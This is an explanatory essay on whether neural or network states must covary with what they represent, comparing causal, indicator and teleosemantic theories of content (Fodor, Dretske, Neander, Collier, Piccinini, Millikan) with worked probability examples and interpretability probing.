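# Must a neural state covary with what it represents? Teleosemantic and functional accounts of content, in brains and in trained networks

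## Content, vehicles and selective covariation

In neuroscience, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually something outside it. Researchers posit such states to explain how an animal, a person or a machine manages a task. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mental representation gives the example of a pedestrian who sees a taxi approaching and either hails it or gets out of its way. The plan forms in the pedestrian's head while the taxi is out in the street, so the explanation needs something in the head that is about the taxi.

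To find out what a state represents, neuroscientists usually look for what it responds to. A cell that fires when a face comes into view, and seldom otherwise, is a candidate for representing faces. Machine-learning researchers do much the same with the internal states of artificial neural networks. Some philosophers think this method is backwards. Ruth Millikan and William Bechtel, a philosopher of science who works on control systems in organisms, both hold that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* gave the first full version of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on functions. If content depends on use, a state might represent something that it rarely or never accompanies. Whether that is possible depends on what "represent" and "accompany" mean, and researchers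 use both words in several ways.

### Vehicle and content

The content of a representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. The belief that today is sunny has the content that today is sunny. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that has the content, such as a neuron's firing rate or a line of ink that represents a river on a map. A vehicle need not resemble what it represents, so a thin blue line can represent a wide brown river. Other parts of the system respond to the vehicle's own properties. A downstream neuron responds to the rate at which spikes reach it, whatever those spikes are about.

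A state can be right or wrong because it has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists the ways people assess mental states: beliefs are true or false, memories accurate or inaccurate, desires satisfied or unsatisfied. Whether a belief about the weather is true depends on the weather and on whether the belief is about sunshine or heat. Desires and motor commands differ from beliefs in that their content is something to bring about. A command to raise the arm is satisfied if the arm goes up and unsatisfied, not false, if the arm stays down.

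A state misrepresents when it has the content C and C is not the case. In the encyclopedia's example, a small fox runs past and Joan believes that there is a cat. Many philosophers regard the capacity for this kind of error as essential to representation, and it is their main reason for distinguishing representing from merely carrying information. In Fred Dretske's sense of indication, for instance, a state indicates C only when C holds, so nothing can indicate falsely.

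The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that a theory of representation must answer. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all. The content-determination question is why a representation has the content it has and no other. Evidence can settle one and leave the other open. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a part of its brain, responds to small moving dark spots and mediates the snap at prey, so they have good reason to treat its signals as representations. But Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) remark in *Use and usability* that researchers still disagree about what those signals represent. Tree rings are the reverse case. If they represented anything, it would plainly be the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them, so many theorists deny that they are representations for the tree.

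### Selective covariation

Let R be the occurrence of some internal state and C some condition in the world. R covaries with C, in the positive sense that matters here, when C is more probable given R than given the absence of R:

P(C | R) > P(C | not R)

As long as R and C each happen sometimes but not always, this is equivalent to P(R | C) > P(R | not C), which means the state occurs more often when the condition holds than when it does not. The covariation is selective if P(R | C) is also greater than P(R | A) for each alternative A under comparison. A state that varies in strength can be counted as occurring when it exceeds a certain level.

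Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 images, 100 of which contain dogs, and records when one unit fires.

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the image | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No dog in the image | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The unit fires 100 times, 90 of them for dogs, so P(dog | firing) is 90/100, or 0.90. It is silent 900 times, 10 of them for dogs, so P(dog | silence) is 10/900, or about 0.011. The overall probability of a dog is 100/1,000, or 0.10, so firing raises it ninefold and silence lowers it to about a ninth.

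The clause about alternatives is needed because a unit can covary with more than one kind of thing. Suppose that the images without dogs include 20 wolves, and that all 10 stray firings are for wolves. Then P(wolf | firing) is 10/100, or 0.10, and P(wolf | silence) is again 10/900. A wolf is about nine times as likely when the unit fires as when it is silent, so the unit covaries with wolves as well as with dogs. It still responds more often to dogs, firing for 90 per cent of them and for only half of the wolves.

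The table doesn't show what the unit represents, or whether it represents anything. The counts are the same whether its content is *dog*, in which case ten of its 100 firings are misrepresentations, or *dog or wolf*, in which case all of them are correct.

The apparent strength of the covariation also depends on which images the researcher chooses. If the set has 10 dogs and the same 900 other images, and the unit behaves as before, it fires correctly 9 times and incorrectly 10 times. P(dog | firing) falls to 9/19, about 0.47, while P(dog | silence) is 1/891, about 0.001. The unit still covaries with dogs, even though more than half of its firings are now errors.

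Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use an imagined experiment to show how a poor choice of alternatives misleads researchers. A participant looks at apples while researchers record brain activity and search for a response to ripeness. If every ripe apple in the set is red and every unripe one green, the researchers cannot tell a response to ripeness from a response to colour. They can separate the two by using a variety that may be green when ripe and testing whether the response still differs between ripe and unripe apples of the same colour.

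The same paper measures the relation with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about the feature gives sensitivity, and dividing it by the total variability of the neural response gives specificity. Both are about 0.73 in the dog table, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they are equal only because the unit fires exactly as often as dogs appear. Mutual information has no sign, so a unit that fell silent for dogs and fired for everything else could score just as high, whereas the inequality above would fail for its firing and hold for its silence.

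### Tuning curves, probes and learned features

Neuroscientists have long measured covariation with tuning curves, which plot a neuron's average response against some property of the stimulus. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) recounts the classic case, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and recorded from the primary visual cortex. Many cells there fired most for an edge at one orientation and less as the edge turned away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve. A flat curve would mean that the response carried no information about orientation. Even a well-tuned cell responds equally to edges tilted by the same angle to either side of its preferred orientation, so an observer needs several cells to tell them apart.

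Researchers usually measure covariation in artificial networks with a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations, the values its units take for a given input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. A tuning curve estimates something like the probability of the state given the condition, P(R | C), while a probe estimates something like the reverse, P(C | R).

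Researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for, whether they are measuring a neuron's tuning or training a probe on a network. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review, counts this among the inherent limits of probing. A probe may also succeed by picking up a correlate of the intended property, just as a neuron that seems tuned to ripeness may be responding to colour. Neither method shows whether anything else in the brain or network uses the information.

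A learned feature is a unit, a direction or some other pattern of activation that forms during training and that researchers treat as a vehicle. A layer's activations for a given input define a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units, and inputs differ in how far along it their activations lie. The weights of a linear probe specify such a direction, so the state R in the definition of covariation may be "the activation lies beyond a certain point along this direction" and need not be the firing of a single unit.

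The word "feature" can mean either a pattern in the input or something inside the model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it the feature vector. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses it for things inside the model, and finds four kinds in the literature: single neurons, directions, the components into which an auxiliary network (a sparse autoencoder) splits the activations, and the nodes of a circuit. Both senses can occur in one paper, as in a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues quoted in the online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* The article says that features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but also that neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs.

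Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, attribute the confusion to a failure to distinguish vehicle from content. This distinction separates research into which conditions in the world a model represents from research into which parts of the model represent them. From here on, "learned feature" always means the vehicle.

Some definitions of a feature require covariation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is both predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of that concept. The causal condition concerns use, while the predictive condition requires covariation, although "expression" allows the covariation to be with the model's output as well as its input. A structure that never covaried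 with a concept in either way could not be a feature for it, however the model used it. This is a reasonable working definition for an experimental field, but it settles by stipulation what Millikan and Bechtel dispute.

### Four readings of "content requires covariation"

The claim that a state must covary with what it represents can mean at least four things.

1. Present covariation: the state covaries with its content now.
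2. Past covariation: the state covaried with its content during the period in which its use was under selection, whether by evolution, learning or training.
3. The function of covarying: covarying with its content is something the state is supposed to do, whether or not it does it.
4. Correspondence of the system: the whole set of states to which it belongs must correspond to the world by some rule, and the single state need not covary with anything.

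Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) defend reading 1 in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*. They write that if neural activity represents a feature of the world, researchers should be able to find the correspondence in correlational data. This is the reading that recordings and probes test directly, and it fits perception best. Pohl and colleagues restrict their framework to representations that carry information about the state of the world, and add that imaginings, hypothetical reasoning and representations of goals can occur independently of that state. Anyone who holds reading 1 for all representations has to explain those cases in some other way.

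The dog unit shows how readings 1 and 2 differ. Suppose that engineers install the trained network in cameras on an island with foxes and no dogs, and that the unit fires for some of the foxes. P(dog | firing) and P(dog | silence) are now both zero, so the unit no longer covaries with dogs as it did in training. On reading 1 it has therefore stopped representing dogs, and its firing can no longer misrepresent a fox as a dog, as it still can on reading 2. A defender of reading 1 might reply that the unit would fire if someone brought a dog to the island, and that its behavior across a wider range of situations is what counts. But then the requirement depends on which situations belong to the range, and that choice needs a justification.

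If a fault scrambles the unit's inputs so that it fires at random whatever the camera sees, it no longer covaries with dogs in any range of situations. It may still have the function of covarying with them, just as a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Dretske's later theory, on which a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, is a version of reading 3.

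For evolved states, if reading 3 holds, reading 2 usually does too, because on the standard account an organ has the function of doing something only if earlier organs of its kind did it and were selected for doing it. A designed device can have a function without such a history. Suppose an engineer builds the first smoke alarm of a new type and connects two wires the wrong way round. The alarm has never covaried with smoke, and there were no earlier alarms of its type that did, but its function is still to detect smoke because the engineer made it for that purpose.

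Reading 4 applies the covariation requirement to the set of states rather than to each single state. If a car's owner always refuels at a quarter full, the needle of the fuel gauge never points to "empty", so there is no record from which to estimate how often the tank is empty when it does. That position still has a content, because one rule assigns a fuel level to every position of the needle, and the driver relies on that rule. Rules of this kind are central to Millikan's theory. If such a rule holds often enough, the commonly used states will normally covary with their contents, but states that occur seldom or never need no record of covariation.

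Rejecting one reading therefore does not mean rejecting the others. For example, showing that a state can represent something it does not now covary with refutes reading 1 but not reading 2.

All four are claims about what content requires. Far fewer philosophers accept the separate claim that covariation suffices for content. Baker, Lange and colleagues describe a usage, common in machine learning, in which any non-constant function of some data represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This usage is convenient for comparing the layers of a network, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. They also imagine someone in prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the wearer's visual states carry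 as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so covariation alone gives no reason to call them mistaken. One can consistently deny that covariation suffices for content and still require it, as Baker, Lansdell and Kording do. Correlation is the first of their four criteria. The others are that the state affects behaviour, that no other state duplicates its role in doing so, and that it has a purpose that distinguishes correct cases from errors.

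Covariation may also be good evidence of content without being sufficient or necessary for it, just as fever is evidence of infection even though each can occur without the other. The strength of this evidence depends on which reading is true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe for a property fails, researchers have strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. On reading 1, such a failure would count heavily against the state having that property as its content. On reading 2, researchers would also need to know how the state behaved while selection or training was shaping its use, and on reading 4, they would need to examine the other states in the set.

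## Theories on which content depends on covariation

Covariation is an attractive basis for a theory of content because it exists whether or not anyone interprets it. Fire is more probable where there is smoke, even in a forest that nobody visits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers in this tradition want to explain what makes a thought about dogs without relying on notions like meaning or aboutness, since those are what need explaining. Causation can also determine what something represents when resemblance can't. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

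Neuroscientists can also measure covariation. In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that experimenters now observe and manipulate neural representations rather than just posit them. They count a signal as a sensory representation if it covaries with an external condition, if similar signals map onto similar external states, and if the system uses the signals to guide behaviour. Recordings can establish the covariation and the mapping. To show that the system uses the signals, experimenters have to intervene, for example by removing tissue, passing current through it, or switching chosen neurons on and off with light.

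Covariation also helps explain why behaviour suits its circumstances. In Dretske's example, a metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools until it closes the furnace's circuit. The furnace comes on in a cold room because the strip's shape varies with the temperature. If the strip bent at random, the furnace would run at random. Similarly, an animal whose inner states were unrelated to the location of food would find food only by luck.

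### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

The simplest way to build on these facts is to identify content with cause. On what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state R represents that C is present if and only if every occurrence of R has C's presence as its cause. The theory meets the demand for a natural basis, but it makes error impossible. Joan's mistake about the fox shows why:

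1. Let R be the state Joan is in when, as we would ordinarily put it, she believes that there is a cat. Cats usually cause R.
2. A small fox runs past and causes R.
3. Not every occurrence of R now has a cat as its cause. On the theory, R therefore does not represent that there is a cat.
4. Every occurrence of R does have either a cat or a small fox as its cause, so its content is *a cat or a small fox is present*.
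5. A small fox is present, so Joan's belief is true.

The same argument applies to any other cause of R. If a drug or an electrode in Joan's brain produces R, then R also represents drugs or electrodes. The cause of each apparent mistake becomes part of the content, so the mistake no longer counts as one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory yields contents joined by "or" where we expected a single one. On the crude theory, P(C | R) must be 1, which is the most demanding form of reading 1 (present covariation), and this relation is sufficient for content.

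*Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's work, gives a looser formulation, on which a type of symbol expresses the property that reliably causes its occurrences. A single fox that causes R is then no problem for the theory. But small foxes seen at dusk may cause R as reliably as cats do, and many cats, such as those asleep behind a sofa, cause no thoughts at all. A defender of the theory therefore has to specify the circumstances in which a symbol's causes determine what it expresses.

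One proposal, which goes back to Dennis Stampe in 1977, counts only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light, a short distance and a brain free of drugs. In those conditions Joan does not confuse foxes with cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several difficulties with this proposal. Even in good light, the pattern that a cat casts on Joan's retina causes R as surely as the cat does. It is also unclear why R should mean *cat* and not *cat in good light*. And the theory has to explain why R keeps the same content in the dark, where Joan is likely to make mistakes.

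Fodor's own solution was that foxes cause R only because cats do. If cats stopped causing R, small foxes would stop too, but Joan could learn to tell foxes from cats and go on responding to cats. This is still a version of reading 1, but it depends on what would happen in other circumstances as well as on what does happen.

### Indication and the function of indicating

Dretske began with a relation that excludes error and then added something to let error back in. On his definition, R indicates C if and only if:

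1. C obtains, and
2. P(C | R) = 1, provided that certain channel conditions hold.

Channel conditions are the background circumstances on which the connection depends. As long as a doorbell's wiring is sound, a ring indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit sets the bell off, a channel condition has failed and the ring does not indicate that anyone is pressing the button.

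This requirement is much stronger than selective covariation. The dog unit in the earlier example fires for some wolves, and P(dog | firing) is 0.90, so its firing does not indicate dogs. It would indicate dogs only if the absence of wolves counted as a channel condition. What a state indicates therefore depends heavily on what counts as a channel condition, and Fodor, among others, objected to the definition for this reason.

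To allow for error, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state R represents C when it has the *function* of indicating C. If R occurs without C, it fails to perform its function but still has C as its content.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he described how learning can give a state such a function. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises the account, conditioning links an inner state to a movement, and the state comes to cause the movement because of what it indicates. Suppose a rat has a state R that occurs only when a lamp is on, and pressing a lever yields food only when the lamp is on. At first R does not affect whether the rat presses the lever. With training, R comes to cause pressing because it indicates that the lamp is on, and indicating this becomes R's function. If a drug later triggers R while the lamp is off, the rat presses the lever and R misrepresents the lamp as lit.

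On this account, covariation also helps explain behaviour, since the rat presses the lever now because R indicated the lamp during training. The account commits Dretske to reading 3, the function of covarying. It also commits him to reading 2, past covariation, because training can recruit R to indicate the lamp only if R indicated it then. It does not commit him to reading 1, present covariation, since the drug can break the present connection without changing what R represents.

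### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske himself saw that knowing a state has the function of indicating something may not settle what it represents. His example was certain ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. Their tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, are attracted to magnetic north and so steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths.

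Whether this is an error depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. If it is the direction of oxygen-free sediment or of the earth's magnetic north, they misrepresent it, because the bar magnet has overridden the earth's field. If it is the direction of the local magnetic field, they represent it correctly, and the bacteria die even though their magnetosomes are working properly.

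The history of selection does not decide between these descriptions. Earlier magnetosomes indicated the sediment by indicating the local field, so whenever selection favoured them for indicating one, it also favoured them for indicating the other. The rat's state R raises the same difficulty, because during training it indicated both the lamp and a pattern of light on the retina.

The difficulty would remain for human vision even if bacteria were too simple to represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories gives the example of someone who sees a chair across a room. The visual state represents a solid object at a distance, which is why the person tries to walk over and sit on it. The person does not try to sit on the light or the pattern of retinal activity, although both carry information about the chair.

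A second route to the same condition is not enough. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing dim light, their inner state might have the function of indicating *local magnetic north or reduced light*. Dretske therefore required that the organism be able to learn any number of new routes. The state would then have no fixed list of nearby conditions to indicate, while the distant condition would stay the same.

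Critics doubt that this solves the problem. It also seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate perceptual systems, which do not depend on such learning. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he kept it for content that explains behaviour. That left him without an account of how innate states come to represent distant things.

### A function of responding or a function of covarying

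Karen Neander proposed a different way of choosing between near and distant causes. She restricted her theory to sensory and perceptual states and defined information in terms of causation. A perceptual system has the function of responding to C by producing R if selection favoured such systems for doing that. R then represents C, the cause to which the system is supposed to respond. To deal with a nearer cause, N, she added a second clause. R represents C and not N if:

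1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. where selection also favoured it for producing R in response to N, it did so because responding to N was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

A visual system responds to reflected light as a means of responding to a red surface, not the other way round, so the second clause selects the surface. Some philosophers question whether this clause fits the rest of the theory. Schulte thinks it does, but argues that it assigns the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including cases of smell.

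Under this clause, a state can represent only something that causes it. Lack of oxygen in the sediment does not cause the bacteria's magnetosomes to point in any direction, so on Neander's view the magnetosomes could at most represent something magnetic.

A rival version replaces causation with probability. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) defends the view that R represents C if and only if the system has the function of producing R in such a way that R covaries with C. R carries information about C when P(C | R) differs from P(C), so C need not cause R. For example, low pressure causes both the fall of a barometer's needle and the storm that follows. A storm is more probable given the needle's fall, so the needle carries probabilistic information about the storm, but it carries causal information only about the pressure. Similarly, selection favoured the bacteria's magnetosomes for covarying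 with oxygen-free water as well as with magnetic north.

The two versions also disagree about toads. The firing of T5.2 cells in a toad's optic tectum triggers the capture of prey. These cells respond best to an elongated object moving lengthwise, or to a moving square whose sides are at most 43 per cent of the width of the toad's snout. Collier calls such objects "wormy". The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* is wormy but distasteful and doesn't count as toad prey, yet it still sets off the cells. Whether an object is prey therefore makes no causal difference to the firing.

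On Neander's version, the firing represents something wormy. On Collier's probabilistic version, it also represents prey, because selection favoured the cells for covarying with both. If the toad snaps at a red earthworm, Neander's theory implies that the state is correct, while Collier's implies that it is correct in representing something wormy but incorrect in representing prey.

Neander regards this double content as a defect because she thinks a theory should assign determinate contents. Collier replies that the two contents explain different things. The content *wormy* explains how the visual circuit processes what reaches the eye, and the content *prey* explains why snapping is appropriate. Neander could answer that prey explains why selection favoured cells with this tuning but need not be part of what the cells represent.

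The argument from guidance gives the probabilistic version some support. A toad eats only if worm-like things are prey often enough, whether or not their being prey causes anything in its brain. Todd Ganson has raised a related problem for Neander, which is that human vision estimates distance partly from cues that are statistically but not causally related to it.

Selection may favour quite weak covariation. Suppose that the toad gains 9 units of energy from a successful snap and loses 1 on a failed one. It then gains energy on average by snapping when the probability of prey is above 10 per cent. If 1 per cent of moving things are prey, and firing raises the probability to 20 per cent, a toad that snaps whenever the cells fire gains an average of 1 unit per snap (9 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8), while a toad that snaps at everything that moves loses an average of 0.9. Selection could therefore favour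 the cells for covarying with prey even if four firings in five were false alarms. Under Dretske's definition, such firing would not indicate prey unless the channel conditions excluded every source of false alarms.

Both versions imply reading 3, and they also imply reading 2 because they base functions on selection. Neander's theory requires that the toad's ancestors had cells that responded to wormy things, and Collier's also allows the function to depend on how often those things were prey.

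Neander relaxes the requirement for some individual states. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, describes a further condition for systems that have the function of producing inner analogues of external items, so that similarities among the inner states match similarities among the items. Such a system might represent a shade of blue that none of its ancestors encountered, because the state for that shade falls between the states for two familiar shades. For these contents, her theory is closer to reading 4, which requires the whole set of states to correspond to the world.

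### Piccinini's conditions

Gualtiero Piccinini combines correspondence of this kind with a causal condition. In 2018 he described what he called "an emerging consensus" that representation, for the purpose of explaining cognition, is structural. A structural representation works like a map, in which relations among the parts correspond to relations among the things mapped. His summary of the consensus included a causal connection from the target, the thing represented, to the internal states. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, defines a structural representation as a system that has the function of possessing four features:

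1. a partial correspondence of structure with its target,
2. activation by signals coming from the target,
3. the ability to guide behaviour with respect to the target, and
4. the ability to be decoupled from those signals, so that it can guide behaviour when the target is not activating it.

The fourth feature lets an animal plan a route to a place it cannot currently see. The second feature still ties the system to its target, because part of the system's function is to respond to the target's signals.

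The agreement may not extend to this causal condition. Artiga (2026) cites ten works in support of structural accounts, but describes the shared view as the claim that mechanisms represent because they use structural correspondences. A theorist can accept that claim and still deny that the target must cause the states that correspond to it. Motor commands are an obvious difficulty for a general causal condition, since the movement comes after the command. Thomson and Piccinini therefore define motor representations separately, as having the function of causing what they represent.

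Piccinini's 2022 account is committed to readings 3 and 4, because it requires functions of the system as a whole and a correspondence between the system's states and the target. It also includes a restricted form of reading 1. He holds that a neuron's content is what it responds to most in relatively good sensory conditions, and that neuroscientists can find this out. He defines a trait's function as its stable contribution to goals such as survival and reproduction, so he does not need evolutionary history to supply it. A damaged item keeps its function, on this account, as long as other items of its type can still perform it.

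Learning gives neural states their particular contents, and because brains never stop learning, Piccinini rejects Dretske's idea that a training period fixes content permanently. He explains error by comparing predictions. If an animal meets a horse on a dark night and activates its representation of a cow, it will expect mooing and a cow's footprints. That state misrepresents the horse because the animal also has a representation of a horse, which would predict what follows better. This explanation works for an animal that already distinguishes horses from cows. But if an animal had no state that predicted the horse's behaviour better, its cow representation would not count as mistaken on this definition, however poor its predictions were.

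## Millikan's theory: producers, consumers and mapping rules

Millikan starts from the part of the system that uses a state and asks what the world must be like for that use to succeed, whereas Dretske, Neander and Piccinini start from what the state indicates or what causes it. "Biosemantics" (1989) is a shorter version of the theory she set out in her 1984 book. Because the theory derives content from functions, it needs a definition of function that does not mention content.

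### Proper functions

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of her definition. For an item to have F as a proper function, it is necessary, and close to sufficient, that one of two conditions holds:

1. The item is a reproduction, such as a copy or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F partly because of the properties it reproduces, and it exists because they did F.
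2. The item is the product of a device that has F as a proper function and that, in circumstances like the present ones, normally does F by producing an item of this sort.

The first condition covers organs such as the heart, which has its function because of what earlier hearts did. It also covers words and customs, which people copy because of their effects.

The second condition gives an item a derived proper function. A chameleon, for example, has a mechanism that rearranges the pigment in its skin to match its surroundings. A particular pattern may never have occurred before, but it has the function of hiding the chameleon because the mechanism hides chameleons by producing patterns that match. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses this case to explain how a unique inner state, such as a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards, can have a function.

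The definition depends on an item's history, not on what it can do now. Millikan's main reason is that an item keeps its function even when it can't perform it, as with the damaged pineal gland. On Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, so a part that can't contribute has no function. His account also implies that clouds have the function of making rain, because they contribute to the water cycle. Millikan accepts that clouds function *as* rain-makers in that cycle, but denies that making rain is what they are for.

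This reliance on history has a strange consequence. If scattered molecules happened to form an exact copy of you, the copy's heart would not have the function of pumping, and on a theory that derives content from functions, its brain states would have no content. Millikan accepts the consequence about functions. Her definition is meant to identify what functions are, as chemistry identifies water with H₂O, and she does not think imaginary cases can refute such a definition. She argues that in the actual world, nothing so complex and well organised lacks a history of selection. Anyone who still finds the consequence incredible could use a notion of function that does not depend on history, such as Piccinini's.

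Historical theories also have to specify which part of the past determines a trait's function. The ancestors of penguins flew, but penguin flippers are not for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

### Normal conditions

A Normal explanation describes how items of some kind performed their function on the past occasions that account for their survival and spread. Normal conditions are those that such an explanation has to include. For the heart, they include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A fuller explanation would also include the source of the impulses and, eventually, gravity. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga stresses that Millikan's theory of content uses the least detailed Normal explanation, which omits such things.

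The capital N distinguishes these conditions from usual ones. A sperm cell has the function of fertilising an ovum, and the presence of an ovum is a Normal condition for doing so, although very few sperm cells ever meet one. People blink when something comes too close to the eye, and most of these blinks keep nothing out. The reflex spread because blinking takes little effort and occasionally prevents an injury, just as a toad can benefit from snapping even if most snaps fail.

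### Producers and consumers

Hearts have functions and Normal conditions, but neither the heart nor the blood it pumps is about anything. Millikan therefore adds a further requirement, which is that a representation must pass from a producer to a consumer. Artiga states the conditions formally. In the letters used earlier, a state R represents a condition C if:

1. the producer has the function of helping the consumer by producing R when C holds, and
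2. the consumer has the function of bringing about some effect, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how it has done so mentions C.

Artiga applies these conditions to the red-backed salamander. One mechanism produces an inner signal in response to odours in the water that usually come from predators, especially garter snakes. A second mechanism responds to the signal by reducing foraging. A salamander that forages less loses chances to eat and mate, so the response benefits it only when a predator is near. The least detailed explanation of the response's past success therefore includes predators, and the signal represents that a predator is near. The odour triggers the signal, but avoiding an odour would not in itself have helped the salamander.

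The producer and consumer can be parts of one animal, as here, or separate animals, but some process must have fitted them to each other. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, say this process can be natural selection, reinforcement learning or deliberate design. Two systems that just happen to interact are not a producer and consumer in this sense, so a forester who reads tree rings does not turn them into representations.

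In *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, Stegmann (2009) objects that many animal signals do not involve the cooperation that Millikan requires, although ethologists routinely credit them with content. In his own theory, the consumer determines the content. The objection has less force for signals inside a single animal, because the animal's sensory and motor systems survive or die together.

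Millikan denies that content depends on the consumer alone, although many commentators have read her, too, as holding that view. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, give the producer and the consumer different roles. The consumer's function determines how the state has to correspond to the world. The state is *supposed* to correspond in that way because the producer makes it for that consumer.

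### The beaver's splash

In Millikan's theory, every representation belongs to a set, and one mapping rule assigns a content to each member. The rule is the correspondence between representations and the world that helps explain how past consumers performed their function when they did so in the way that led to their selection.

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The diving response has the function of getting them away from danger. On the occasions when diving saved beavers, there was danger in that place at that time. When there was none, the beavers only wasted energy. This gives the rule:

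splash at place *l* and time *t* → danger at place *l* and time *t*

Suppose a beaver slaps the water beside the dam at ten past six. Under the mapping rule, the splash has the content *there is danger by the dam at ten past six*. A splash at the far end of the pond at nine has the content *there is danger at the far end of the pond at nine*. The two splashes may sound alike, but their contents differ because time and place are part of the signal. If the first beaver mistook a drifting log for a predator and there is no other danger, its splash is false.

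Changing when or where the splash occurs changes the time or place in its content in the same way. One kind of splash therefore yields many possible signals, including splashes in a pond that beavers dammed last week, where no beaver has ever given or heeded an alarm.

### The honeybee's dance

In the splash, time and place stand for themselves. The honeybee's dance has two more features that vary, and each stands for something else. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances a figure of eight, waggling along a straight run in the middle. The run's angle to the vertical corresponds to the nectar's direction relative to the sun, and the run's length corresponds to the nectar's distance. The bees that follow the dance then fly out to look for food.

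To derive the rule, start with what these bees do. When the run is at an angle θ to the vertical, they fly at an angle θ to the direction of the sun, and a longer run sends them further. Their response has the function of getting food. On the past occasions when it did so in the Normal way, there was nectar where they flew. If we suppose for simplicity that distance is proportional to the duration of the run, *w*, the rule is:

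run at angle θ lasting *w*, danced at hive *l* and time *t* → nectar at angle θ from the sun, at distance *k* × *w* from *l*, at *t*

Let *k* be 1,000 metres per second, a round figure for illustration. A bee dances with her run 40 degrees clockwise from the vertical, for 1.5 seconds, when the sun is at a compass bearing of 150 degrees. The dance maps to a bearing of 150 + 40 = 190 degrees and a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 = 1,500 metres, so its content is *there is nectar 1,500 metres from this hive, on a bearing of 190 degrees, now*. If she makes the same movements later, when the sun has reached 185 degrees, the bearing in the content is 225 degrees. Either dance is false if there is no nectar at the place it maps to.

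The rule also covers dances that no bee has ever performed. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, supposes that by chance no bee has danced at 84 degrees to the vertical. If a bee did so now, its dance would have the derived proper function of sending other bees off at 84 degrees to the sun, and it would have the corresponding content. The dance would have this content without any record of covariation, like the fuel gauge's "empty" position, as reading 4 (correspondence of the system) allows.

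Millikan compares this capacity for new contents with our ability to understand new sentences. Shea points out that, unlike part of a sentence, the length of the run has a truth condition by itself. It is correct if there is nectar at that distance in some direction. The phrase "is tall", for example, is neither true nor false until someone combines it with a name.

### Directive and pushmi-pullyu representations

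So far, the content of each signal has been a condition that must already hold. To contrast such contents with those of desires and commands, Millikan uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list that can serve as either an inventory or a shopping list. If the list does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory and in the bag when it is a shopping list.

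Millikan calls a representation "directive" when it has the proper function of guiding its consumer to produce a certain condition, and that condition is its content. Desires are directive. Most of them may go unsatisfied, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be satisfied. They still have content, because an item can have a function that it seldom or never performs.

The content of a descriptive representation, by contrast, is a condition that has to hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the Normal way. Suppose I believe there is an umbrella in the hall closet and go to fetch it because I want to stay dry. The belief can help me stay dry in the Normal way only if the umbrella is there, which is what makes it a belief about an umbrella in the closet.

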